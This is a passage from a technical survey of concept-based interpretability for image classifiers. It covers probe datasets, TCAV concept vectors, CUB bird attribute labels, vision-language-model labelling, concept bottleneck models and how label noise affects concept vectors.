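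Another experiment used a plainly unsuitable probe dataset, ADE20K, to name neurons in a classifier of bird species. The best matches for the strongest activations included "pool table" and "car". People rated the relevance of these explanations at an average of 1.51 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for explanations based on bird photographs and a concept list written for birds.

Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their method works only as well as its dataset, because a neuron that detects something missing from Broden can't score well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) propose a partial remedy in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They redraw the probe dataset 100 times from its own pictures, name the neuron each time, and report the set of names that together account for 95 of the 100 runs. A neuron with an unstable name then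 gets a long list instead of a single name. This shows when a name depends on which pictures were drawn, but the guarantee holds only if the right concept is among the candidates, and redrawing can't add a concept that the original pictures lack.

### Vectors that classify well but point in different directions

The comparison most relevant to TCAV is between the CAVs trained on each dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one CAV per dataset for each of 32 concepts, all with a base rate above 1 percent. They measured how well each CAV recognised its concept by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it. Guessing would give 50 percent. The average AUC was good for both datasets, at 92.0 percent for ADE20K and 88.1 percent for Pascal.

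The two vectors for a concept nevertheless pointed in very different directions. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.087, which corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. The paper gives this mean in a table but gives the average as 0.078 in the text. The second figure is evidently the median, since the 32 values in the appendix have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078. The closest pair, for "ceiling", had a similarity of 0.267. The two vectors for "rock" had a similarity of −0.024, although both recognised rocks fairly well.

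An example with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose that a concept raises both activations by 2 in either dataset. In the first dataset, the other things in the pictures give neuron 1's activation a variance of 9 and neuron 2's a variance of 1. In the second dataset, these variances are swapped. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the best linear classifier weights each neuron by the concept's effect divided by the variance. The two vectors then point along (1, 9) and (9, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.22, even though the concept has the same effect on the neurons in both datasets. Each vector has an AUC of 93 percent on its own dataset.

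The vector's direction can change the explanation. If the gradient of a scene's logit is (1, −0.5), the concept sensitivity is −0.39 along the first vector and 0.94 along the second, so the concept appears to lower the score with the first dataset and raise it with the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the vectors and did not report sensitivities or TCAV scores, so their result shows that the scores could disagree but not how often they do. They also did not report testing the vectors on each other's datasets. In the two-neuron example, the first vector would still have an AUC of 70 percent on the second dataset, which would show that it had captured part of the concept.

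Differences in base rates don't explain these low similarities well. The base rates for "chair" are close, at 16.7 percent in ADE20K and 13.5 percent in Pascal, but its two vectors have a similarity of only 0.034. The objects' surroundings may explain the low similarities better. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K's show the whole bedroom.

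A low base rate does make it harder to tell how good a vector is. Yan and colleagues give a margin of error for the AUC of a fixed direction, measured on n pictures of which a share ρ show the concept:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Here δ is the probability that the true error is larger than the margin. With δ at 5 percent, the margin for "dog" is about 4 percentage points on Pascal and 14 on ADE20K, even though ADE20K has nearly twice as many pictures.

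The figure of 0.087 also needs a benchmark. The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within 0.04 of zero. Fourteen of the 32 concepts have a similarity of more than twice that, so the pairs of vectors are more alike than random directions would be. Two vectors trained on different halves of the same dataset would provide a more useful benchmark, but the paper doesn't include one.

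Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, made a similar comparison with chest X-rays. They trained vectors for atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, on batches of 500 X-rays from two large collections. The average similarity was 0.10 between vectors from different collections, but only 0.27 and 0.22 between vectors from the same collection. Those last two figures may be too high, because their wide spread suggests that the averages include each vector's similarity of 1 with itself. When the researchers averaged several vectors from each collection before comparing them, the similarity between collections rose to 0.41. Much of the disagreement between single vectors therefore came from which X-rays were in each batch. The network was of a different type and the batches were far smaller than ADE20K or Pascal, so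 these numbers don't apply directly to the scene classifier, but its figure of 0.087 may well exaggerate how differently the two datasets represent a concept.

The size of the problem also depends on the concept. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares linear classifiers trained on different data for the same concept. The similarity between these classifiers was at most 0.20 for the concept of orientation and considerably higher for other concepts.

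Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and they describe a way to compare candidates. They replaced the network's final layer with a new one, trained on only the probe pictures to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer matched 75.7 percent of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7 percent with Pascal. The researchers call this a strict upper bound on what an explanation from that dataset can account for. That seems too strong, because the original layer computed every prediction from the same activations, so a perfect match exists and the probe pictures were insufficient to find it. The test is still useful for ranking datasets and takes little computation. The researchers concede that there are few labelled datasets to choose from, which is a harder problem.

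### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the scene

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed and uses it to recognise the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that the bed should then be easier to learn than the bedroom. To test this, they trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. They report that activations from a network trained on Places365 gave similar results.

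The researchers measured learnability by average precision. They sorted the pictures by the classifier's score, from highest to lowest. At each picture that showed the concept, they calculated the share of pictures so far that showed it, and then they averaged these shares. To compare common and rare concepts and scenes, they adjusted the figures as if each appeared in one picture out of 365.

The median score was 7.6 percent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. The researchers then took ten scenes and looked at the five concepts that another explanation method ranked as most important for each. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3 percent, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9 percent down to "screen door" at 9.6. For water parks, three of the five were easier than the scene. The researchers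 conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, although that alone doesn't make it correct.

A network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer, so that conclusion doesn't follow. For example, bathrooms might always contain five particular objects that other rooms never contain. The network might have a detector for each object, each right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the network labels a room a bathroom whenever at least three detectors fire, it will be right 84 percent of the time. It then recognises the scene more accurately than any of the objects, even though it uses only the object detectors to do so.

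The comparison also favours the scenes. Their scores come from a network trained on 1.6 million photographs with scene labels, whereas a concept could be included in the test with little more than ten positive examples. The score for screen doors may be low because Broden has too few pictures of them, even if the network can detect them.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found neurons that were useful despite low overlap scores. In another scene classifier, the area where one neuron responded strongly had an overlap score of only 9 percent with labelled airplanes, yet the neuron could tell pictures of airplanes from other pictures with 85.6 percent accuracy when both groups counted equally. If only one picture in 365 showed an airplane, a detector with that accuracy on each group would raise about 61 false alarms for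 every airplane it found, a precision below 2 percent. They also switched off four neurons that detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. This kind of experiment is better evidence of what a network uses than a comparison of learnability.

Low learnability is still a useful warning, particularly for the regression explanations. They rely on human labels, so they can list an object that the network can't detect if it often appears in the same rooms as something the network does detect. If "screen door" has a high coefficient for bathrooms but screen doors are hard to predict from the network's activations, the analyst should suspect that the concept is a proxy for something else.

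### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection compares each neuron with all 1,197 Broden concepts. To find out how many concepts a person can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

In the main task, each participant saw a photograph, a list of concepts and explanations for four possible scenes. The participant ticked every concept visible in the photograph, and the computer added the matching coefficients into a score for each scene. The participant then guessed which scene the network had predicted. Separate groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

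| Explanation | Participants | Visible concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed a larger share of the concepts, but the predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8. For the concept groups, a prediction counted as correct if the ticked concepts gave the highest score to the scene the network had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which perfect ticking would have led to the right answer, so all the errors came from ticking. In practice, explanations would do worse, because they don't always match the network.

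People predicted the network slightly better with the concept explanations than with the example photographs, but the difference is well within chance. The standard deviations were between 22 and 30 percentage points. If these describe differences between participants, the 4.8-point gap between explanations with 8 concepts and the examples has a standard error of almost 8 points. The study is therefore not good evidence that the concepts helped people predict the network better, and the concepts took longer to use.

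The participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing a chart of how often each kind matched the network's prediction. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, at 33 percent, followed by 8 at 28 percent and 32 at 21 percent. Only 6 percent chose 64, and one participant wrote "the lesser, the better".

Ramaswamy and colleagues summarise these results as an upper bound of 32 concepts, but the evidence for that number is thin. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and recognition fell more between 8 and 16 than between 16 and 32. The bound is based mainly on the participants' preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer debugging a network may accept a longer list than these participants did.

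Recent work supports the general preference for short lists. *Clarity* (2026) gives an example from its human study, a picture of chaparral (dry scrubland) that shows 13 of the listed concepts. One model selected 20 concepts and got 10 right, while another selected 54 and got 11 right, so a reader of the second list has to go through 34 more concepts for one more correct one. Longer lists also don't always describe the network more accurately. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) compares methods that find their own concepts. As the number of concepts grew, several methods barely improved, or got worse on at least one measure, and two improved steadily but then levelled off.

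### Why an audit needs a longer list

The participants had to look for every concept by eye. In an audit, software can measure the network's response to hundreds of concepts, and a person needs to read only the results that stand out. Auditors therefore don't need to test fewer concepts just because people can read only a limited number of results.

Testing fewer concepts would make an audit less safe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that concept probes can identify only what researchers were already looking for, so an auditor who cut the list to 32 familiar concepts before starting would be more likely to leave out a shortcut such as the hospital tag in the hand X-rays.

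Some newer methods test many concepts but show the reader only a few. *ConSim* (2025) is an experiment that uses language models in place of human readers. Some of its explanations draw on 500 concepts, but the reader sees only those whose importance exceeds a threshold. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues search for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction when all the others are erased from the network's activations. For one group of ship pictures, "harbour" alone was enough. A few such short explanations covered most of the pictures they examined.

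An auditor who tests 1,197 concepts at a significance threshold of 5 percent should expect about 60 to pass by chance, even if the network uses none of them. The Bonferroni correction, which Kim and colleagues used for their concept test, would lower the threshold to about 0.00004. That would leave few false alarms, but the audit could miss a shortcut with a modest effect unless the auditor had enough labelled pictures to measure it precisely.

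## Bird photographs: concepts from experts, from language models and from the classifier itself

An audit that tests hundreds of concepts needs a set of labelled pictures for each one. Researchers have tried several ways of producing these sets from one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). People labelled the photographs by hand, vision-language models (VLMs) labelled them again, and a newer method takes concepts from inside a bird classifier and names them afterwards. Most of this work trains concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then use them to predict the species, so not all of it applies to testing an existing classifier.

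### Attributes from a bird guide, labels from a crowd

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr. The concepts come from an online tool for identifying birds and are arranged as 28 questions. One question asks for the colour of the belly, for example, and offers 15 colours. Each of the 312 possible answers became a yes-or-no attribute, and most of them describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the questions for every photograph, which gave about 3.7 million labels.

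The vocabulary therefore reflects what birdwatchers know. Later papers often call the labels "expert" labels, but Koh and colleagues point out that each one came from a single worker who was not a birding expert. They add that some attributes are hard to tell apart. One worker might call a belly red while another calls it rufous (reddish-brown).

The workers also rated their certainty from 1 to 4, and researchers disagree about what the lowest rating means. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) treats it as the least confident answer. Its experiment imitates realistic errors by corrupting labels with a probability of 10 percent at rating 4, 20 percent at rating 3 and more at lower ratings. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) treats a 1 as "not observable", in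 which case a 1 for leg colour may only mean that the legs are behind a branch. An analyst looking for negative examples should leave such pictures out, since nobody could tell whether the bird had the attribute.

### Why 112 attributes remain

Most studies use a processed version with 112 attributes. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same labels, chosen by majority. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it, and otherwise none does. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 of the 200 species had after this step.

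Voting removes some random mistakes but introduces other errors. If 45 percent of a species' photographs have the label "red belly" and another 45 percent have "rufous belly", neither colour has a majority, so the species gets neither label. In a species whose males are red and whose females are brown, whichever sex appears in fewer photographs gets the other sex's colour. A photograph that shows only the bird's head still gets labels for its tail and legs. The filter also removes every attribute that fewer than 10 species share, so an analyst who starts from the remaining 112 attributes can't test whether a classifier recognises a species by a mark that hardly any other species has.

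Saralajew and colleagues compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agree on about 82 percent of picture-attribute pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84 percent among the roughly 55 percent of pairs whose labels have the highest certainty rating, so careless guessing by workers can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

An agreement of 82 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because only about 20 percent of the voted labels are positive. Answering "absent" every time would give about 80 percent agreement. If the original labels are also 20 percent positive and the disagreements split evenly between the two directions, 11 percent of all pairs would be positive in both versions and 9 percent only after the vote. There would then be only a 55 percent chance that a photograph's own annotator saw a white belly when its voted label is "white belly".

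### Accuracy that the concepts cannot explain

To test how much the attributes reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on each photograph's original labels, without the photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5 percent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 percent, so the attributes are informative, but widely used bottleneck models identify more than 70 percent of the birds, supposedly from the same attributes.

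Part of the gap may be legitimate, because a network can detect how yellow a breast is, while the label records only yes or no. The researchers therefore treat 37 percent as a rough reference rather than a ceiling. The rest of the gap may be leakage, meaning that a model's concept scores carry information about the class that isn't part of the concept's meaning. For instance, a score for "curved beak" might encode the general look of one species.

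Voted labels encourage this, because every photograph of a species has the same list of attributes. A model that recognises the species can predict the whole list without using the beak or the wings, and it will score 100 percent on the concepts. To see where the extra information came from, the researchers limited each concept score to a small patch of the photograph. A separate classifier trained on the concept scores then fell from 72 to 43 percent accuracy, close to what is achievable from the attributes alone.

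Even then, the scores often depended on the wrong part of the bird. With voted labels, the model used the head as a proxy for concepts about the body, wings and tail. This makes sense, since the head may be enough to recognise the species when the tail is out of the frame. In another type of bottleneck model, covering the relevant part hardly changed the concept score.

### Concept lists written by language models

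Few fields have a ready-made vocabulary like the bird guide's, so researchers often ask a language model for one. For each class, they ask which visible features would help identify it, then pool and filter the answers.

Odd entries can get through the filters. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from three published CUB lists. They include "loud, rasping voice", which a photograph can't show, "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a mineral, and, from another list, "a trackpad or mouse". The three lists are also longer than the human one, with 370, 723 and at least 2,000 concepts compared with 112.

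Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, filter more systematically. They want a general vocabulary for testing whether AI models use the right part of a picture. They gather 21,352 candidates from existing datasets and picture captions, then give them in batches of 50 to three language models from different companies. Each model checks whether a candidate is well formed, visible in a photograph, indivisible and neither too broad nor too specific. These checks should remove, respectively, "of the", "important", "red striped shirt" and "2012 Honda Civic". A concept stays if at least two models accept it. One model then receives the whole surviving list at once so that it can find duplicates across batches, which leaves 3,011 concepts.

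A vote works well if the models make different mistakes. If each model misjudged 10 percent of the candidates, independently of the others, the majority would misjudge only 2.8 percent. But language models probably share many mistakes, and a vote can't fix unclear criteria. Chen and colleagues list "happy" among the concepts that the filter should reject as not visible, but they tell the models to accept it because a facial expression is visible.

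The right filter also depends on the classifier. The models have instructions to reject "white belly" because it combines "white" and "belly". This rule suits a general vocabulary, but "white belly" is one of the 112 CUB attributes, and many of the others have the same form. One species can have a white belly and another white wings, so an analyst who tested "white" and "belly" only separately would miss the feature birdwatchers use to tell them apart.

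### Labels from vision-language models

A VLM can then label the pictures. Debole and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- CLIP converts pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space. The cosine similarity between the vectors for a photograph and "white belly" serves as a score.
- Grounding DINO is an object detector that accepts free text. It draws a box around whatever matches the phrase, or finds nothing.
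- LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about pictures, receives a yes-or-no question for each concept.

The three datasets used have known concept labels, and every method received the dataset's own list of concepts, which removes the problem of bad lists. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and the task is to spot a red pill shape. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes, such as "smiling" or "wearing necktie". The third dataset, CUB, has 112 attributes.

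The table gives the precision of the machine labels (the share of positive machine labels that match the reference) and their recall (the share of reference positives that the machine also labelled positive).

| Labels from | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

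CLIP produces similarity scores rather than yes-or-no answers, so the researchers trained a small classifier for each concept to convert CLIP's vectors into labels.

The labels were worst for Shapes3d, which has the simplest pictures. About 14 percent of its labels are positive, so LLaVA's precision of 13 percent is no better than labelling at random. Debole and colleagues suspect that such artificial pictures are too unlike the photographs the VLMs were trained on. The concept names probably made the task harder too, since the list distinguishes a "slightly big object" from a "big object", and a model can't place the boundary between them without examples.

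The excellent results for CUB probably exaggerate how well the VLMs recognise concepts in images. The question to LLaVA began by naming the species in the picture. If the reference labels were the usual voted ones, which are the same for every bird of a species, LLaVA could have answered correctly from text about that species in its training data, without using the photograph.

### Good predictions from poor concepts

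Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on the machine labels and on the reference labels. They measured leakage by checking whether the concept scores reveal more about the class than the true concepts do. They ranked the k concepts from the least to the most correlated with the class. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they trained one linear classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. Both classifiers predict the class. If F_true(ℓ) and F_model(ℓ) are their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect predictions, the leakage is

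LEAK = average of max(F_model(ℓ) − F_true(ℓ), 0) ÷ (1 − average of F_true(ℓ))

If the true labels gave 0.6 at every step and the model's scores gave 0.8, the leakage would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5.

They also measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each concept score is informative about only one true concept and 0 if each is equally informative about all of them. The table compares the results for a model trained on the reference labels with the range for three published methods that use VLMs.

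| Dataset and labels | Class F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, reference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d, VLM | 0.52–0.96 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.06–0.81 | 0.24–0.28 |
| CelebA, reference | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA, VLM | 0.97–0.99 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.42–0.92 | 0.21–0.29 |
| CUB, reference | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB, VLM | 0.27–0.68 | 0.45–0.91 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.18–0.60 |

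The concept AUCs come from *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that evaluated the same methods. The 2025 paper reports values as low as 0.17 as concept AUCs, although guessing would give 0.5. Those values look more like average precision, for which guessing would give the share of positives.

On CelebA, the models with VLM labels predicted gender slightly better than the model with human labels, even though their concepts were much worse, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have no reason to suspect a problem. Their disentanglement of 0.21 to 0.29 is what would result if each score were equally informative about 13 to 18 of the 39 concepts, compared with between 2 and 3 for the model with human labels.

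LLaVA's labels produced the highest leakage of all on CelebA, 0.99. The question to LLaVA also named the class there, which was the person's gender. That alone could explain much of the leakage, because a VLM may answer differently about lipstick when the question includes the word "male".

The low leakage on CUB is not reassuring, because the measure counts only information beyond what the true labels contain. A full set of voted labels already identifies the species, so very little can count as leakage.

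### A few human labels for many pictures

In the follow-up, Debole and colleagues combine a small number of human labels with a large image model. Two photographs of yellow-breasted birds may have similar vectors in the image model even if the model's own answer about yellow breasts is unreliable. The researchers therefore use the vectors to spread the human labels, with a statistical method called a Gaussian process. Its measure of similarity between pictures with vectors z and z′ is

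K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² ÷ 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are fitted to the labelled pictures. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61 percent of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1 percent. A new photograph thus takes its labels mainly from its closest labelled neighbours. If it has none, the method reports high uncertainty, which can also guide people to the labels most worth adding.

The experiments used a budget equivalent to 340 fully labelled pictures. That is 0.71 percent of the training pictures for Shapes3d and 1.4 percent for CelebA. With CLIP's vectors, the F1 score for concepts was 0.91 on Shapes3d and 0.69 on CelebA, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for the best method using only VLM labels. CUB is smaller, so the same budget covers 7 percent of its training pictures:

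| Source of the CUB concept labels | Concept F1 | Species F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People, all training pictures | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| People, 7% of training pictures | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid with CLIP | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Hybrid with DINOv3 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

DINOv3 is an image model that learned without labels and is used here separately from the text-based detector. The hybrid that uses it beats even the bottleneck model with all the human labels, but that model has a smaller, older network, so the labels are not the only difference. Voted labels may also inflate the hybrid's results on CUB, because a method that finds the nearest bird of the same species can copy that bird's whole list of attributes.

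The improvement on Shapes3d and CelebA is therefore better evidence that a few human labels can help a lot. However, labelling even 340 CUB photographs requires 38,080 answers, because each photograph has 112 attributes. Choosing the most uncertain labels helped only slightly on CUB. Choosing pictures at random instead lowered the concept F1 from 0.82 to 0.81 with CLIP and did not change it with DINOv3.

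### Concepts taken from the classifier, then named

People and language models may list concepts that a classifier never learned. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead take their concepts from the classifier itself. They call their method the Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM).

It first looks for recurring patterns in a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few ingredients. For a photograph with activations a, it computes

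h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E) and then â = W_D h + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h measures how strongly one pattern is present, and the matching column of W_D gives the pattern's direction in the layer. Training adjusts the weights W_E and W_D and the offsets b and b_E to bring the rebuilt activations â close to a. It also penalizes the sum of the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. For a CUB classifier with 512 activations in the chosen layer, the autoencoder had 512 possible patterns but used fewer than 8 per photograph on average. The classifier kept about 98 percent of its accuracy when it ran on the rebuilt activations.

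The researchers discard patterns that almost never occur and ask GPT-4.1, a model that accepts text and pictures, to name the rest. For each pattern, GPT-4.1 receives 10 photographs in which the pattern is strongest, with the relevant area highlighted, and 10 in which it is absent. The researchers choose half of the second group for their similarity to the first, so that the name has to capture a fine difference. They tell GPT-4.1 not to use class names, since "shrike" would explain nothing about how the classifier recognises a shrike. Merging names with nearly identical meanings leaves 278 concepts for CUB, such as "black mask across eyes".

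A name is only a hypothesis about what a pattern means, so De Santis and colleagues have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 photographs per concept instead of using the patterns themselves as concepts. Up to 500 of these photographs have the pattern, and an equal number don't. GPT-4.1 receives them in grids of 25, alongside a grid of the pattern's strongest examples. A new layer learns to predict the labels, and a final layer predicts the species from them. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly 44 dollars for all 278.

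### How good the new labels are

De Santis and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 against the original CUB labels for 293 attributes, using 25 photographs for each. Given only the attribute's name, the model agreed with the human label 65.91 percent of the time. Adding 25 reference pictures raised the agreement to 69.46 percent, and showing the photographs one at a time instead of in a grid raised it to 74.00 percent. For ImageNet, however, showing them one at a time would have raised the labelling cost from 370 to 9,250 dollars.

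They warn that these figures are not a reliable measure of the quality of GPT-4.1's labels, because the CUB labels are very noisy. When GPT-4.1 and a single crowdworker disagree about whether a bird has a rufous belly, either could be right. The comparison between procedures is more reliable, since all of them were measured against the same noisy labels.

To test whether bad reference pictures mislead GPT-4.1, the researchers also replaced 5 of the 25 reference pictures with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2 percent of new photographs showing that other attribute, compared with 19.8 percent of ordinary negatives. They conclude that the contamination has no meaningful effect, but the test was small, with one such photograph for each of 293 attributes. The results are compatible with an increase of as much as 8 percentage points.

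The bottleneck model identified 73.70 percent of the birds, close to the original classifier's 76.67 percent, while using about five concepts per prediction. But two other experiments by the group show that species accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the labels. When the group replaced GPT-4.1 with an openly available model, the AUC for predicting concepts fell from 90 to 74 percent, while species accuracy, averaged over several levels of complexity, fell only from 74.18 to 74.02 percent.

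They also replaced the concepts in an earlier method with random phrases such as "bird pizza". That method assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in photographs of those species. With one or two meaningless concepts per prediction, the method still came close to the original classifier's accuracy. If "bird pizza" can be positive only for one species, a detector trained to find it learns to recognise that species. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers had the same detector look for every concept in every photograph. In M-CBM, too, random phrases did about as well as real concepts when each prediction used 10 or more.

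*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also starts with patterns from a sparse autoencoder, but keeps the list shorter by adding concepts in rounds. Each round compares a small bottleneck model with a more accurate "teacher" model and finds the pictures on which the two models differ most. It then looks for patterns in the areas that the teacher uses and the small model ignores, and adds the one that explains most of the remaining difference. The concepts are named last, when there may be only a few dozen, and the paper recommends that a person check every name. An accurate name can still reveal a shortcut, which someone who knows the subject is more likely to notice in a list this short.

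### What applies to an existing classifier

Some findings about concept bottleneck models don't apply to testing an existing classifier with CAVs. Leakage in the strict sense doesn't arise, because the classifier never trained on the concept labels and its predictions don't pass through them. The accuracy losses measured with noisy labels don't apply either. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), corrupting 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy on CUB by 16.6 percent, and corrupting 30 percent lowered it by 51 percent, mostly because of errors in the concept labels. With an existing classifier, such errors would affect only the explanation, not the predictions.

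The findings about the labels do apply, because a CAV depends on its examples. If an analyst trains a vector for "white tail" on voted labels, the positives include photographs in which no tail is visible, and the vector may represent the heads of white-tailed species. If the analyst has a VLM check for "black mask" only in photographs of shrikes, the vector may represent shrikes rather than the mask. The shrike logit would then rise along that vector, and the test would appear to confirm that the classifier relies on the mask.

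*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses machine labels to build CAVs for existing classifiers, including bird classifiers. A language model suggests attributes for each class, and an image model outlines them in photographs of that class. The CAV is the average activation vector for the outlined regions minus the average for regions showing other concepts. Using only these regions should keep much of the background out of the vector.

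Their filter would limit an audit, however, because it favours concepts that appear often in a class and cover the object itself. If a bird classifier recognised ducks by the water around them, the filter would tend to discard the water concept. Patterns from a sparse autoencoder are more promising for finding such shortcuts, and an analyst could test their directions on the original classifier without training a bottleneck model. The analyst would still need to check the patterns' names against labelled pictures.

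Caltech notes that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, so the probe dataset may include pictures that a network trained on ImageNet was trained on.

### When most positive examples are wrong

False positives matter most for rare concepts. Suppose that a VLM labels 10,000 photographs and wrongly accepts 19.8 percent of those without the concept, as GPT-4.1 did. If half of the pictures in GPT-4.1's grid test showed the attribute, its overall agreement of 69.46 percent implies that it found about 59 percent of the real cases. With these two rates, the positive set looks like this:

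| Photographs with the concept | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,950 | 990 | 75% |
| 20% | 1,180 | 1,584 | 43% |
| 5% | 295 | 1,881 | 14% |
| 1% | 59 | 1,960 | 3% |

The labeller is equally good in every row, but 97 of every 100 photographs it marks as positive for the rarest concept don't show it. Some of GPT-4.1's apparent mistakes were probably the crowdworkers', so the true false-positive rate may be lower. But even with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, only 11 percent of the positives for that concept would be correct. For 90 percent to be correct, the labeller could wrongly accept no more than about one in 1,500 of the photographs without the concept. Preselecting likely pictures, as M-CBM does, helps because it makes the concept more common among the pictures to be labelled.

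The effect of labelling mistakes on the CAV depends on the kind of mistake. If the CAV is the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative sets, false positives that are a random sample of the pictures without the concept shorten the vector without changing its direction. For the concept in 20 percent of the photographs, 43 percent of the positive set and 11 percent of the negative set actually show it, so the vector shrinks to about 31 percent of the length it would have with perfect labels. An analyst would need roughly 10 times as many pictures to measure its direction as precisely as with perfect labels. For the concept in 1 percent of the photographs, the vector shrinks to 2.4 percent, and the analyst would need about 1,700 times as many pictures.

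Real labelling mistakes are rarely random. When a VLM labels pictures for red bellies, most of its mistakes will be rufous bellies labelled as red. Suppose that a red belly shifts the activations of two neurons by (1, 0), a rufous belly shifts them by (0, 1), and the negative set contains neither. If 43 percent of the positives are correct and the rest are rufous, the concept vector is (0.43, 0.57), which is 53 degrees away from red. If only 3 percent are correct, it is (0.03, 0.97), almost exactly the rufous direction. Adding more pictures labelled in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its direction.

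The machine labels can still save work if a person checks the positives. Kim and colleagues found that 30 examples were enough for a concept. If 1 percent of the photographs show the concept, a person would have to look through about 3,000 unsorted photographs to find 30 real examples, but only about 1,000 of those that the VLM marked as positive.

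## The stripes test repeated with different images

An analyst who repeats the stripes test gets a slightly different answer each time, even with perfect labels, because each run uses a new batch of random photographs. The size of the difference depends on how many images each run uses, how the analyst fits the CAV and how they turn the sensitivities into a score.

### How quickly the vector settles

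In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau study the usual situation, in which concept images are scarce and random images are easy to get. They keep the concept images fixed, repeatedly draw N random images from the training data, and measure how much the CAV changes between draws by summing the variances of its entries.

The simplest CAV is a difference of means, the average activations of the concept images minus those of the random images. Only the second average changes between runs, and it is taken over N independent draws. The CAV's total variance is therefore T/N, where T is the variance of the activations among single random images, again summed over all entries. Using ten times as many random images reduces the variance to a tenth.

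For a CAV fitted by logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the same rate takes a long proof and four assumptions:

- The random images surround the concept's average. In every direction from that average, a certain share of them lies farther out.
- The classifier's threshold shifts at a predictable rate as random images come to outnumber concept images.
- Extremely large activations are rare.
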